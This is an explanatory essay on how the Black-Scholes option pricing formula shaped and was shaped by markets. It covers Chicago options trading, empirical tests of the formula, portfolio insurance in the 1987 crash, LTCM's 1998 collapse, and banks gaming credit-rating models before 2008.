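Black and Scholes listed the "ideal conditions" under which they derived the formula. In *Option pricing with discontinuous returns*, Robert C. Merton repeats the economist Paul Samuelson's warning that a departure from the formula creates an arbitrage opportunity only if these assumptions hold with certainty. In 1973 they were far from holding, and MacKenzie calls those about market conditions "wildly unrealistic".

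Black and Scholes assumed that traders pay nothing to buy or sell stocks or options. But commissions were high everywhere, and they reported large transaction costs in the existing options market. Even a tiny charge on each trade would make continuous hedging impossibly expensive, because it involves an unlimited amount of trading. Traders have to adjust their hedges now and then instead, which leaves them with some of the risk.

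Neuberger imagines a trader who knows that a stock's volatility is 30 per cent and pays $10 for an option that the formula values at $12. She hedges once a day and loses $2, because the prices at which she happened to trade fluctuated by only 20 per cent. She can still insist that the theory is right and that she would have made her profit if she had traded continuously. No loss could prove her wrong, because nobody can trade continuously.

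Black and Scholes also assumed that traders can borrow any part of a stock's price at the riskless rate. In the worked example, the option's seller borrows $53.23 to help buy $63.68 worth of stock. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T prevented investors from buying stock entirely on credit, and they paid more than the riskless rate on what they could borrow.

The formula also assumes that short selling carries no penalty, so the seller immediately receives the full price of the borrowed stock. In 1973, stock lenders kept this money as security and passed on only some of the interest, or none. The law also restricted short selling. Black (1976), in *Speculation, New Ventures, and the Economy*, mentions the high cost of borrowing stock and uptick rules, which banned short sales while a stock's price was falling.

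Short selling matters most to a trader who wants to profit from an underpriced option. Suppose the option in the worked example costs $9 instead of $10.45. The trader buys it and hedges by selling $63.68 of stock short. If the stock's lender holds the proceeds and pays no interest on them, the trader loses about $3 in interest over the year, more than the $1.45 discount on the option. Such an option could stay underpriced even if every trader knew the formula.

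The formula assumes that the stock price follows a lognormal random walk with constant volatility. This means that the price's percentage changes are random, that they are as large on average in one month as in another, and that the price never jumps. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. Samuelson (1965) had objected to an older model in which the price itself followed a bell curve, because that allowed the price to fall below zero, whereas limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid.

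The lognormal assumption fixed that problem, but real prices do jump, if only because exchanges close at night. If a stock closes at $104.90 and opens the next morning at $105.10, nobody can adjust a hedge at $105. Black and Scholes also accepted that volatility might change substantially over the life of a warrant, which can last for years. Most options last for months, so assuming constant volatility was less unrealistic for them.

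The remaining assumptions caused less trouble. Black and Scholes assumed that the interest rate is constant, that the stock pays no dividends and that the holder can exercise the option only on its expiry date. Many stocks pay dividends, which can make early exercise worthwhile. Merton showed that without dividends, a rational holder would never exercise a call early, so the right to do so adds nothing to its value.

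Brokers, exchanges and regulators can change commissions, lending rules and the terms of short sales, and these did change after 1973. The model's assumptions about them could therefore become more accurate without any economist revising it. But the model also assumes that stock prices follow a random walk, which regulators cannot mandate.

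## How the options market came to fit the formula

In the years after 1973, option prices in Chicago moved closer to the Black-Scholes formula, and the market became more like the one Black and Scholes had assumed. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo connect these changes in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They argue that the theory succeeded because traders used it for arbitrage, which changed prices, and because market conditions changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it discovered existing price patterns. They also give the theory some of the credit for the new conditions, so their account has two feedback loops, one through prices and one through the market's rules and costs. If they are right, this is a case of Barnesian performativity.

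### Standard contracts

Before 1973, Americans traded options on shares in a small market in New York, where brokers arranged contracts one at a time. The strike price was usually the stock's price that day. A six-month option sold on Tuesday might have a strike price of $50 and another sold on Thursday might have one of $52. The two would also expire on different days, so traders could seldom compare one option with another.

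The new exchange fixed a small set of strike prices and expiry dates for each stock, much as the Chicago Board of Trade had once sorted wheat into grades. Options that differed only in strike price now traded a few feet apart. Finnerty (1978), in *The Chicago Board Options Exchange and Market Efficiency*, reports that trading grew from 34,599 contracts in May 1973, the exchange's first full month, to 1.5 million a month during 1976. By then the American Stock Exchange was trading another 800,000 a month.

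Standard contracts made it possible to test the formula by looking for the flat line, which requires options that differ only in strike price. Traders also need such options if they want to buy the cheaper of two similar ones and sell the more expensive one.

### Black's sheets

Much of the trading in Chicago went through market makers, who stood on the floor and bought and sold options with their own money. They had to quote prices within seconds, in a shouting crowd, while the stock price was moving. That left them too little time to work out a Black-Scholes price by hand with a table of the bell curve.

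Fischer Black therefore did the calculations in advance and sold sheets of the results by subscription. MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, treats these sheets as part of how the theory entered the market. Each sheet covered one stock. Possible stock prices ran down the left-hand side, with the strike prices next to them, and the body of the sheet gave the formula's value for each option on successive Fridays. The hedge ratio, multiplied by 100, appeared beside each value in smaller type. For the option in the earlier worked example, a trader would have found 10.45 and, next to it, 64. The trader could see what the option was worth and how many shares would hedge it without understanding logarithms.

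The formula does not supply a stock's volatility, so Black had to estimate it before he could calculate option prices, and he printed his estimate at the top of the sheet. A trader who followed the sheets was relying on Black's forecast as well as his mathematics. If every subscriber had sold options priced above the sheet's values and bought those priced below them, prices would have moved towards the values the formula gave using Black's volatility estimates.

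Many people on the floor despised the sheets at first. Traders told MacKenzie and Millo that colleagues had mocked them as unmanly for relying on theoretical values, and had even snatched the sheets and thrown them away. A real trader was supposed to feel where the price was going. This scorn suggests that the first users did not simply take up a habit the floor already had. It also became expensive, because traders who could tell which of two options was overpriced could make money from those who could not.

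Arbitrage could affect prices without every trader using the sheets. Nicolas Brisset, an economist who has reassessed this history, describes traders as using the model to anticipate option prices. A market maker who expected others to trade at the formula's value had a reason to quote a price close to it, even if he thought the formula was wrong.

### How spreaders flattened the line

The traders most important to the argument were "spreaders", who bought one option and sold another on the same stock. They used the formula to calculate each option's implied volatility from its price, then sold the option with the higher implied volatility and bought the one with the lower.

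A one-year call on the $100 stock from the worked example, with a strike price of $100, sells for $10.45, which implies a volatility of 20 per cent. At that volatility, the call with a strike price of $110 should cost $6.04, but somebody on the floor is offering $8.03, which implies 25 per cent. A spreader sells ten of the $110 calls for $80.30 and buys seven of the $100 calls for $73.15.

She gets these quantities from the hedge ratios, which are about 0.45 for the $110 call and 0.64 for the $100 call. If the stock rises by $1, she loses about $4.50 on the ten calls she has sold and gains about $4.46 on the seven she owns. A small fall reverses the gain and loss, so a small move in either direction has little effect on her overall position.

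If the price of the $110 call soon falls to $6.04, the spreader buys back the ten calls for $60.40, sells her seven for what she paid, and makes $19.90. If instead the bidder was right about the stock, and the $100 call rises to $12.34, which implies the same 25 per cent volatility as the $110 call, she makes $13.23 on the seven calls she owns. She profits either way, as long as the two implied volatilities converge, and doesn't need to know the stock's true volatility. This avoids the problem with Black's estimates, since any error in them affects both options.

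Her trades help to bring the implied volatilities together. When she and others sell the $110 call, its price falls, and when they buy the $100 call, its price rises. If the prices reach $7.23 and $10.83, the implied volatilities are 23 and 21 per cent, and the gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two. The line on a graph of implied volatility against strike price is now flatter.

It need not become completely flat. Suppose it costs the spreader 25 cents per option to open and later close the position, or $4.25 for all seventeen options. Trading on a gap of one percentage point would earn her about $4 at most, so she would leave it alone. When trading costs less, spreaders have a reason to close smaller gaps.

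The position also carries risk. If the spreader never adjusted it and the stock ended the year at $150, she would owe $400 on the calls she had sold and collect only $350 on those she owned. After counting the $7.15 left over from setting up the position, she would lose about $43. Ignoring interest, she would make money if the stock finished below about $136. To avoid such losses, she has to adjust the quantities as the stock moves, which she can't do during a sudden jump.

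Still, spreading had a practical advantage over the hedge Black and Scholes described. A spreader hedges one option with another and may not have to buy any stock, so she avoids the commissions on shares and much of the need for credit. This helps explain how option prices could become consistent with one another while the conditions for hedging with stock were still far from those the model assumed.

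### How closely prices fitted

Black and Scholes tested the formula in *The Valuation of Option Contracts and a Test of Market Efficiency* (1972), before the Chicago exchange opened. Their data came from the diaries of a New York broker, who had recorded every option contract written for his customers in the late 1960s. They estimated each stock's volatility from its past prices, used the formula to price each option, and calculated what a trader would have earned by buying underpriced options, selling overpriced ones and hedging with stock. If market prices had matched the formula, these positions would have earned no more than the riskless rate.

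Black and Scholes found only a rough fit between their formula and market prices. As MacKenzie recounts, sellers generally got favourable prices, and buyers systematically overpaid for options on low-volatility stocks relative to options on high-volatility ones. Trading costs in New York were too high for a speculator to profit from the pattern. The test could not show whether implied volatility was the same at every strike price, because too few options on the market differed only in strike price.

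Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, ran similar tests in Chicago with daily prices from the exchange's first seven months. MacKenzie reports that prices there at first differed from the model even more than they had in New York. In Galai's paper, published in 1977, hedged trades based on the formula made money on average before costs. They made less if the trader had to wait until the next day to act on a mispricing, and a charge of 1 per cent on each trade removed most of the profit.

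Some of these deviations may have come from the data. In *Empirical tests of boundary conditions for CBOE options*, Galai checked Chicago prices against limits that hold whatever the stock's volatility is. For example, a one-year call with a strike price of $100 on a $100 stock must cost at least $4.88 when the interest rate is 5 per cent, because the holder can put off paying the $100 for a year. He found that closing prices in the stock and options markets were not well synchronised. If an option last traded at two o'clock and the stock kept moving until the close, the two closing prices were never available at the same time.

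An option's last trade of the day may come before its stock's, so comparing their closing prices can make a correctly priced option look mispriced. Suppose a $100 call last trades at $10.45 and the stock then rises to $101. Someone who compares the closing prices will calculate an implied volatility of about 18 per cent instead of 20, although the option's price matched the formula when it traded. Early researchers could have mistaken many such timing differences for mispricing.

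Mark Rubinstein, a finance professor at Berkeley, largely avoided this problem in a 1985 paper. He used the exchange's time-stamped records of all reported trades and quotes for the 30 most active groups of options between August 1976 and August 1978. This let him compare pairs of options on the same stock, priced at nearly the same moment, that differed only in strike price or only in expiry date. If the model were exactly right, neither option in a pair should have had the higher implied volatility more often than the other.

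Implied volatility often differed between options with different strike prices, and the pattern was too consistent to be chance. But its direction changed during the two years. Options with low strike prices tended to have the higher implied volatility in one part of the period, and those with high strike prices did in another. The deviations were typically small, at a few per cent of the option's price. MacKenzie concludes that by the second half of the 1970s the gaps between Chicago prices and the model had shrunk "to the point of economic insignificance".

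In a later paper, *Implied Binomial Trees* (1994), Rubinstein examined options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The prices of these options fitted the model closely in the year or so before the stock market crash of October 1987, but the fit worsened afterward.

Together, the studies make it likely that the fit improved, but they don't measure the improvement exactly. Black and Scholes, like Galai, tested whether options were correctly priced given an estimate of the stock's volatility. Rubinstein tested only whether option prices were consistent with one another, which is in one way an easier test to pass.

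Some evidence also suggests that mispricings shrank from one day to the next. In *The Information Contained in Option Prices and Market Efficiency*, a Purdue University study, Stubblebine calculated implied volatilities in Chicago and then followed the options that seemed mispriced. Their prices soon began to return towards the model's values. A trader acting on the mispricings could have made only a marginal profit, even with very low costs. This is roughly what one would expect if traders were already looking for such opportunities and had left only the small ones. Some of the apparent correction, however, could again come from prices recorded at different times.

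By 1987 the economist Stephen Ross could call option pricing theory "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics".

### Testing the model and trading on it

Mathew Gladstein worked for the brokerage Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, which had hired Scholes and Robert C. Merton to help it price options. He later told MacKenzie that on the exchange's first day he found calls selling for perhaps 30 or 40 per cent more than the model's values. He phoned Scholes in alarm. Scholes talked to Merton and told Gladstein that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to trade with.

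The figure for the gap rests only on Gladstein's recollection a quarter of a century later, and it depended on the volatility he had put into the model. He first treated the gap as evidence against the formula, but soon came to see it as a chance to make money. By selling the expensive calls, he helped push their prices toward the formula's, narrowing the gap.

MacKenzie makes the same connection for spreading. Researchers tested the model by looking for the flat line, while spreaders looked for options that were off the line and traded until the difference was too small to be worth pursuing. When Rubinstein compared pairs of options from 1976 to 1978, traders had already used the same formula to check those prices for the same kind of error.

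A flat line was therefore partly evidence that spreaders were good at their job, and weaker evidence that the model correctly described how stocks move. Spreaders could bring every option on a stock to the same implied volatility, say 22 per cent, without being able to control how much the stock itself fluctuated.

Because tests of the formula matched the way traders used it, trading with the formula could improve its fit. This match does not show whether the formula gave the correct price all along.

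### From gambling to efficient pricing

The other loop runs through market conditions, including whether people were allowed to trade options at all. Illinois outlawed options in 1874, and the United States nearly did the same after the crash of 1929. In 1934 the country set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate the stock market. *Creation of a Market Network* (Millo, 2004) explains that the memory of the crash, which many people blamed on speculation in stocks and options, shaped the agency's outlook. When the Chicago traders proposed an options exchange in the late 1960s, they met what Millo calls an "immensely hostile regulatory reaction".

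Millo explains the SEC's acceptance of an options exchange largely without reference to the formula. In the early 1960s, the agency's staff spent more than two years studying American securities markets in detail. Traders on one exchange often knew little about the others, so the staff became some of the best-informed people in the industry, and exchanges began to consult them about their plans. The SEC grew more confident and more willing to intervene. It had seen a new exchange as a threat to its goals, but through its dealings with the options traders it came to see one as a way to extend its influence.

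Economists helped win approval for the exchange. The Board of Trade commissioned a consultants' report, to which Princeton economists contributed, that argued options were a useful investment. MacKenzie and Millo consider economics crucial to restoring the legitimacy that derivatives (contracts such as options, whose value depends on another asset) had lost in the first half of the twentieth century. But the exchange opened in April 1973, slightly before Black and Scholes's main paper was published. The economic argument that mattered at that stage was about the general benefits of options and did not depend on a particular pricing formula.

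The formula could contribute more after trading began. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that Black-Scholes had removed the issue of gambling by legitimizing hedging and efficient pricing. "I never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options," he said.

The formula could plausibly have this effect. Unlike a gambler who sells a call as a bet that the stock won't rise, a trader who sells the same call for $10.45 and keeps buying and selling shares according to the hedge ratio is not betting on the stock's direction. The trader can also show a regulator how the price was calculated. But Rissman was speaking for a successful exchange, many years later, and he described his view of the formula's influence as his own judgement. The SEC had already approved the exchange when the critics fell silent, and some of them may have lost interest because options caused no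 disaster.

The formula may also have helped the exchange to grow by making options cheaper. Earlier booms in options trading had usually faded, and MacKenzie suggests that options had cost too much for buyers to exercise them at a profit often enough. A seller who doesn't know how to hedge will want a large safety margin. Once sellers had a price they trusted and a way to reduce their risk, they could charge less, which made options more attractive to buyers. More trading then made it easier to find someone to take the other side of a hedge.

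### Credit and costs

Regulation T restricted the borrowing that Black and Scholes had assumed. Since 1974, it has let ordinary investors borrow no more than half the price of the stock they buy. The seller in the worked example planned to borrow $53.23 for each option she sold. Under this limit she could borrow only $31.84 and would have to supply the other $21.39 herself.

MacKenzie originally wrote that the model was used to free market makers from this restriction. As long as their stockholdings stayed close to the hedge ratio, he reported, they could buy the stock entirely with borrowed money. He called this "a delightfully direct loop of performativity", because it meant the formula had been used to make one of its own assumptions true. If a market maker had sold 100 options with a hedge ratio of 0.64, she could have bought 64 shares on credit, but not 200, since the extra shares would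 have been a bet on the stock.

MacKenzie later corrected his claim about Regulation T, so the example is weak evidence that a regulator made a model's assumption true by rule in Chicago in the 1970s. It still shows what a regulator would have to do to achieve this.

The assumption that trading costs nothing also became more realistic, and here the formula had at least some influence. A large bank may hold thousands of options on the same stock, some bought and some sold. If the options it has sold require a hedge of 64,000 shares and those it has bought offset 60,000 of them, it needs to buy only 4,000. It can calculate these figures because the theory gives a hedge ratio for every option. MacKenzie argues that the assumption of no trading costs became close to true for the biggest investment banks, partly because they managed their portfolios with the theory and its descendants. This applies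 mainly to the later market in contracts between institutions, and much less to a Chicago market maker in 1975.

Lower costs also strengthened the loop that worked through prices. If the spreader's costs in the earlier example fell from $4.25 to $1, a gap of one percentage point would become worth closing.

### What the formula did not cause

Most of the fall in the cost of trading shares had causes other than the formula. The New York Stock Exchange had long charged fixed minimum commissions, with no discount for large orders or frequent customers, which made it expensive to hedge options with stock. Millo shows that the SEC opposed fixed commissions because they put brokers on the smaller regional exchanges at a disadvantage and raised prices for investors. This dispute began well before Black and Scholes had a formula. The end of fixed commissions in May 1975 brought the market closer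 to their assumptions, but it would probably have happened without their work.

The effect of computing is harder to separate from that of the model. Computers reduced the cost of processing trades of every kind, regardless of option theory. But MacKenzie points out that people also needed them to apply the theory to trading and to test it against market data. Black's sheets covered so many stocks, strike prices and dates that nobody would have calculated them all by hand every week. Producing them took both a computer and a formula, so it makes little sense to ask what share of their effect belongs to each.

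Political change also made the options market more like the model. The Depression had damaged Americans' faith in markets, but in the 1970s inflation combined with weak growth damaged their faith in government intervention, and free-market economists such as Milton Friedman gained influence. Black and Scholes used "ideal conditions" to mean conditions simple enough for the mathematics, and neither campaigned to bring them about. Others thought markets with low costs and few restrictions were ideal in the ordinary sense, and wanted to create them. The reforms they won made the model's assumptions more realistic, but they would have wanted the same reforms without the model.

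The loop through market conditions is therefore the weaker part of MacKenzie and Millo's account, if they mean that this formula changed those conditions. Healy (2006) remarks in *The Scottish Verdict*, about finance theory in general, that "to shape is not to determine." The formula probably helped options seem respectable and helped traders economise on hedging. But it had little to do with the end of fixed commissions, and it arrived too late to explain why the SEC approved the exchange.

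The loop through prices is much harder to explain without the formula. Cheap trading, fast computers and friendly regulators would have encouraged arbitrage of some kind, but traders would still have needed a standard of comparison to judge that $8.03 was too much for one call when another cost $10.45. Thorp and Kassouf had found one without the formula, by drawing curves through the past prices of warrants. But traders who relied on such curves would have pulled prices towards what similar options had usually cost, with no particular reason to make implied volatility the same at every strike price.

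## How using a model can make it less true

Option prices in Chicago fitted the Black-Scholes formula closely until the American stock market crashed in October 1987. Some of the selling on the day of the crash came from investors following the theory behind the formula. If their selling deepened the crash, this was counterperformativity, because using the model made the world less like it. MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish this from an ordinary poor fit, which is common because markets seldom behave exactly as any model assumes.

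### Portfolio insurance

A put option can insure someone who owns shares against a fall in their price, but the insurance is expensive. With the figures from the earlier worked example, a one-year put with a strike price of $100 should cost $5.57. In 1976 Hayne Leland, a financial economist at Berkeley, realised that investors could get similar protection without paying the full price of a put. They could use Black and Scholes's hedging method to imitate an option instead of offsetting one. He helped set up a firm that sold this protection as "portfolio insurance". During the boom of the 1980s, more and more large investors bought it from his firm and its competitors.

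Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of shares that track a stock index, which stands at 100. To imitate the put, the fund needs a short position equal to about 36 per cent of its holding, which it can create by selling index futures. If the index soon falls to 90, the required short position rises to about 57 per cent, so the fund has to sell futures equal to another 21 per cent of its holding, worth about $19 million at the new price. If the index falls to 80, the required position rises to 78 per cent. If the index recovers, the fund buys futures back.

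In the model, the share price follows its random walk whatever the fund does. This is a reasonable assumption for one pension fund, but not for many large investors who all have to sell at the same time. Suppose insured funds hold $50 billion of shares, and every $2 billion of sales lowers prices by 1 per cent. When the index falls from 100 to 99, the funds have to sell about 2 per cent of their holdings, or $1 billion. This lowers prices by another half a per cent, which requires another $500 million of sales, and so on. The falls add up to about 2 per cent, twice the original fall.

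If the funds held $120 billion, each round of selling would cause a fall 1.2 times as large as the one before. The starting price would then be an unstable fixed point, meaning that the price would stay there if undisturbed but move further and further away after any disturbance. In a real market, the selling would slow once other investors thought shares were cheap enough to buy.

Traders call this situation a "gamma trap". Gamma is the rate at which the hedge ratio changes as the price moves, so a hedger has to trade more when gamma is higher. Buying real puts would not necessarily have avoided the trap, because a dealer who sold the pension fund a put and hedged it would have had to sell futures in the same way.

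### The crash of 19 October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6 per cent, more than on any single day in 1929. The S&P 500 index fell by about 20 per cent. Two-month futures on that index, the portfolio insurers' main tool, fell by 29 per cent.

*Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices* (Jackwerth and Rubinstein, 1996) examined how option prices changed after the crash. MacKenzie and Bamford cite its figure of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for the probability of the fall in futures under the lognormal random walk. As a rough calculation, if volatility is 20 per cent a year, the standard deviation of a day's return is about 1.3 per cent. A 29 per cent fall is about 27 times as large on the logarithmic scale that the model uses, and a bell curve gives almost no probability to anything so far from the average.

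This shows that the model was badly wrong about share prices that day, but it doesn't show that people's use of the model was the reason. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view. According to this theory, a moderate fall in share prices led portfolio insurers to sell futures, which made futures cheap compared with the shares in the index. Arbitrageurs then bought the futures and sold the shares, which pushed share prices down further.

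Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that only portfolio insurance can plausibly explain the order and size of the falls. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, treats it as one factor among several. Other suggested causes include rising interest rates, a bill to limit the tax benefits of takeovers, and the end of a speculative bubble. Share prices also fell heavily in October 1987 in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance, which is hard to explain if insurance was the only cause.

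The insurers probably made the fall worse. They had to sell into a falling market, and the futures they sold fell further than the index, although part of that gap may be due to the index using out-of-date prices for shares that had stopped trading. Leland recalled his firm's futures trader warning that making all the required sales would drive prices "to zero". But nobody can rerun the day without the insurers, and MacKenzie and Bamford accept that the size of the insurers' contribution remains uncertain. They call the crash counterperformative only to the extent that the insurers' sales made it worse.

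The crash also made the insurance less effective. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, writes that the crash undermined two conditions that every such programme needed: low trading costs and continuous prices. If the index in the pension fund example dropped from 100 to 80 before the fund could trade, the fund's short position of 36 per cent would earn about $7.3 million, whereas real puts would gain about $11.4 million. Rubinstein reports that most programmes still kept clients above the promised minimum return, but that many performed worse than expected.

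### The volatility skew

Before the crash, options on the same index had roughly the same implied volatility whatever their strike price, as the formula predicts. Afterwards, implied volatility fell as the strike price rose, a pattern called the volatility skew. *Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash* describes the change as "dramatic and permanent".

Suppose the index stands at 100, and one-year options with a strike price of 100 have an implied volatility of 20 per cent. At that volatility, a put with a strike price of 80 should cost 69 cents. If it sells for $2.12, its implied volatility is 28 per cent. Under the model, the index has only one volatility over the year, so the two options' prices contradict it.

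An obvious explanation is that traders had learned that large falls are more common than the model assumes. A distribution has "fat tails" if extreme events are more common than under a bell curve. Jackwerth and Rubinstein calculated the probabilities that would justify option prices. They found that a fall of three standard deviations over a year, or about 36 per cent, had become about ten times as likely as under the lognormal model, at roughly 1 in 74 instead of about 1 in 740. A fall of four standard deviations, or about 46 per cent, had become about a hundred times as likely, at roughly 1 in 320 instead of about 1 in 32,000.

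These "risk-neutral" probabilities combine how likely investors think a fall is with how much they will pay for protection against it, so they are not forecasts. Fire insurance likewise costs more than the average loss from fires. Jackwerth (1996) tried to separate the two by estimating the actual probabilities from past returns, including any fat tails in the data, and then working out how much investors must dislike risk to pay the prices they did. Before the crash, the results agreed with standard economic theory. Afterwards, investors' estimated aversion to risk was negative over part of the range, as if they would pay to take on risk. Jackwerth attributes this to overpriced puts with low strike prices. If he is right, the skew is too large to be only a correction for fat tails.

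Past returns may be a misleading guide, though, because they include very few crashes, and investors may reasonably fear one that hasn't happened yet. *Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles* models how a sudden fall can lead investors to expect more such falls, which permanently changes option prices. Options traders in 1987 had good reason to revise their expectations. MacKenzie recounts that on the night after that year's crash, the clearinghouse of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which collects money from traders who have lost and pays those who have gained, had to move about twenty times the usual sum. A bank agreed to cover the last $400 million only three minutes before trading was due to start.

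Traders now found the spreading that had flattened the line in the 1970s much more frightening. A trader who sells the put with a strike price of 80 for $2.12 makes $1.43 if its price falls to the 69 cents that the formula gives at 20 per cent volatility. If the index instead drops by 29 per cent in a day, the put is worth about $11. Even if she has hedged by selling about 0.13 units of the index for each put, she loses about $5, more than three times the profit she hoped for. To flatten the line again, traders would have had to sell insurance against another crash to everyone who wanted it.

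If the crash caused the skew, and hedging with the formula made the crash worse, then people who used the formula helped end the period in which it fitted. The second condition is more doubtful. MacKenzie called the performativity of option theory "incomplete and historically specific" in 2003, and Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, also emphasises that financial phenomena can resist a theory.

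### Imitating Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a private investment fund), began trading in 1994. Its founder, John Meriwether, had led a famous group of bond traders at Salomon Brothers, and Scholes and Robert C. Merton were partners. The fund nearly went bankrupt in September 1998. In *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his book on finance, MacKenzie argues that imitation by other traders was an important cause.

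LTCM practised arbitrage between similar assets. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell jointly owned an oil group and split its income 60 to 40. In 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 per cent more than this split justified, so LTCM sold them short and bought Shell. Such trades earn little relative to the money they tie up, so the fund borrowed heavily. In August 1997 it managed $126 billion, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital. Its investors earned more than 40 per cent after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

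LTCM relied on its positions being nearly independent. The price of Shell, for example, had no obvious connection to the Italian bond market. Over five years of data, the correlations between positions were usually 0.1 or less, and LTCM assumed about 0.3 in its calculations to be safe. During the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7.

Suppose a fund has thirteen positions, and the yearly profit on each has a standard deviation of $10 million. The standard deviation of the total profit is about $53 million if the correlation between every pair of positions is 0.1, about $77 million if it is 0.3, and about $111 million if it is 0.7. A fund that has set aside enough money for a correlation of 0.1 may run out if the correlation rises to 0.7, even if no single position has become riskier.

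MacKenzie thinks the correlations rose partly because so many other traders held the same positions. Other banks had been copying Meriwether's group since its days at Salomon. The economist Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the mid-1980s, told MacKenzie that less skilled traders watched what Salomon bought and adjusted their own models until those models made it look cheap too. After LTCM became successful, managers asked their traders why they weren't making as much. In January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Many traders also found the same opportunities independently, and together they all held what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions.

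At first, the imitators probably helped LTCM. When other traders also bought Shell and sold Royal Dutch, the two prices should have converged faster, as the theory of arbitrage predicts. But in July 1998 Salomon's new owners closed its American arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly, causing losses for everyone who held similar ones. In August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt. Traders who had lost money there sold other positions to raise cash, which moved prices against the remaining holders. Some of those holders then had to sell because their managers, investors or risk limits would not allow larger losses. LTCM lost 44 per cent of its capital in August.

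The premium on Royal Dutch shares rose above 17 per cent at times during the crisis. In theory this made the trade more attractive than ever, and the premium did disappear in 2001, but LTCM could not wait that long. As news of its losses spread, the banks on the other side of its trades tried to get as much collateral as possible before it failed. LTCM owed more collateral when the options it had sold were worth more, so the banks valued them using the highest implied volatilities they could justify. These unfavourable valuations cost LTCM about $1 billion in September. The rush for collateral was much like the run on the elder Merton's Last National Bank. Fourteen banks eventually put in $3.6 billion and received 90 per cent of the fund in return.

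The usual explanation of the crisis is a "flight to quality", in which frightened investors sold risky assets and bought safe ones. MacKenzie agrees that this happened, but he looks for price changes it cannot explain. LTCM had sold five-year options on American, British, French, Swiss and German stock indices, but not on the Japanese Nikkei. From June and July to September, average implied volatility rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points on the indices where LTCM had sold options, but by only 4.7 points on the Nikkei.

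He similarly compares swap spreads, the gap between the fixed interest rate in certain contracts between banks and the yield on government bonds. A flight to quality should widen this gap everywhere. LTCM had bet on a narrower gap in Britain and the United States, where it grew by 0.40 and 0.23 percentage points. In France, where the fund had bet on a wider gap, it grew by only 0.06 points. This fits the idea that traders were closing positions like LTCM's, since closing them would have pushed the French gap down.

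This evidence is better than most in the history of finance, because MacKenzie worked out in advance where the two explanations would differ. It still has weaknesses. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so he had to use LTCM's portfolio as a guide to theirs, and the price data came from the fund's successor, JWM Partners. He also compares 1998 with September 2001, when terrorist attacks set off another flight to quality. By then traders may have had only a tenth as much money in this kind of arbitrage, and JWM Partners roughly broke even that month.

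LTCM is a less clear case of counterperformativity than portfolio insurance. MacKenzie argues that mathematical models mattered less to the fund than journalists supposed, and anyone could see the difference between the Shell and Royal Dutch prices without a model. By copying the fund's strategy, imitators made two assumptions less true: that its positions were nearly independent and that arbitrageurs would move in when price gaps widened. Many imitators never used LTCM's risk calculations.

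### Designing debt to fit the ratings

In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks and fund managers exploited models that credit-rating agencies used. A rating is an agency's view of how likely a borrower or a security is to default, from AAA for the safest down through BBB to "junk". Many institutions could buy few or no junk securities, and banking regulators used ratings to help decide how much capital a bank needed. A high rating could therefore be very valuable to the seller of a security.

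A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only when much of the pool defaults. Suppose a pool contains two bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if both default. Its chance of a loss is 1 per cent if the defaults are independent, but 10 per cent if the bonds always default together. The rating of the top tranche therefore depends heavily on the correlation between defaults.

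*‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces the history of Gaussian copula models, which estimate how losses on such a pool are distributed. In a simple version, the modeller gives each borrower a random number from a bell curve, and the borrower defaults if the number is low enough. The numbers are correlated because they all depend partly on a shared factor, roughly the state of the economy. With a correlation of 0.3, both bonds in the example default about 2.2 per cent of the time.

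In 2001, the rating agency Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit). It had very little data on how such securities behaved, and had carried over its figure for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, explain that because this correlation was modest, a bank could put BBB tranches of many subprime mortgage securities into a new CDO and get an AAA rating for most of it.

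The agencies also let anyone download their software, so a bank could try one pool after another until it got the rating it wanted. Some of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used or built programs that searched for the pool with the highest interest payments that would still get the desired ratings. Suppose the rating software treats two mortgage securities as equally safe, but one pays 7 per cent and the other 8. The second probably pays more because buyers think it riskier. A CDO's designer will choose it anyway, because the rating is the same. After hundreds of such choices, the pool is full of securities whose risk the software underestimates, even if its estimates are accurate on average across all securities.

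MacKenzie and Bamford call this "gaming" and consider it the counterperformative process most central to the crisis. The ratings of new securities stayed broadly the same while the debts behind them got worse. Demand from CDOs also crowded out the traditional buyers of the riskier mortgage tranches, who had usually examined the loans carefully. Lenders could then sell worse loans. Subprime mortgage securities defaulted at around a hundred times the rate Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs made from such securities, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion.

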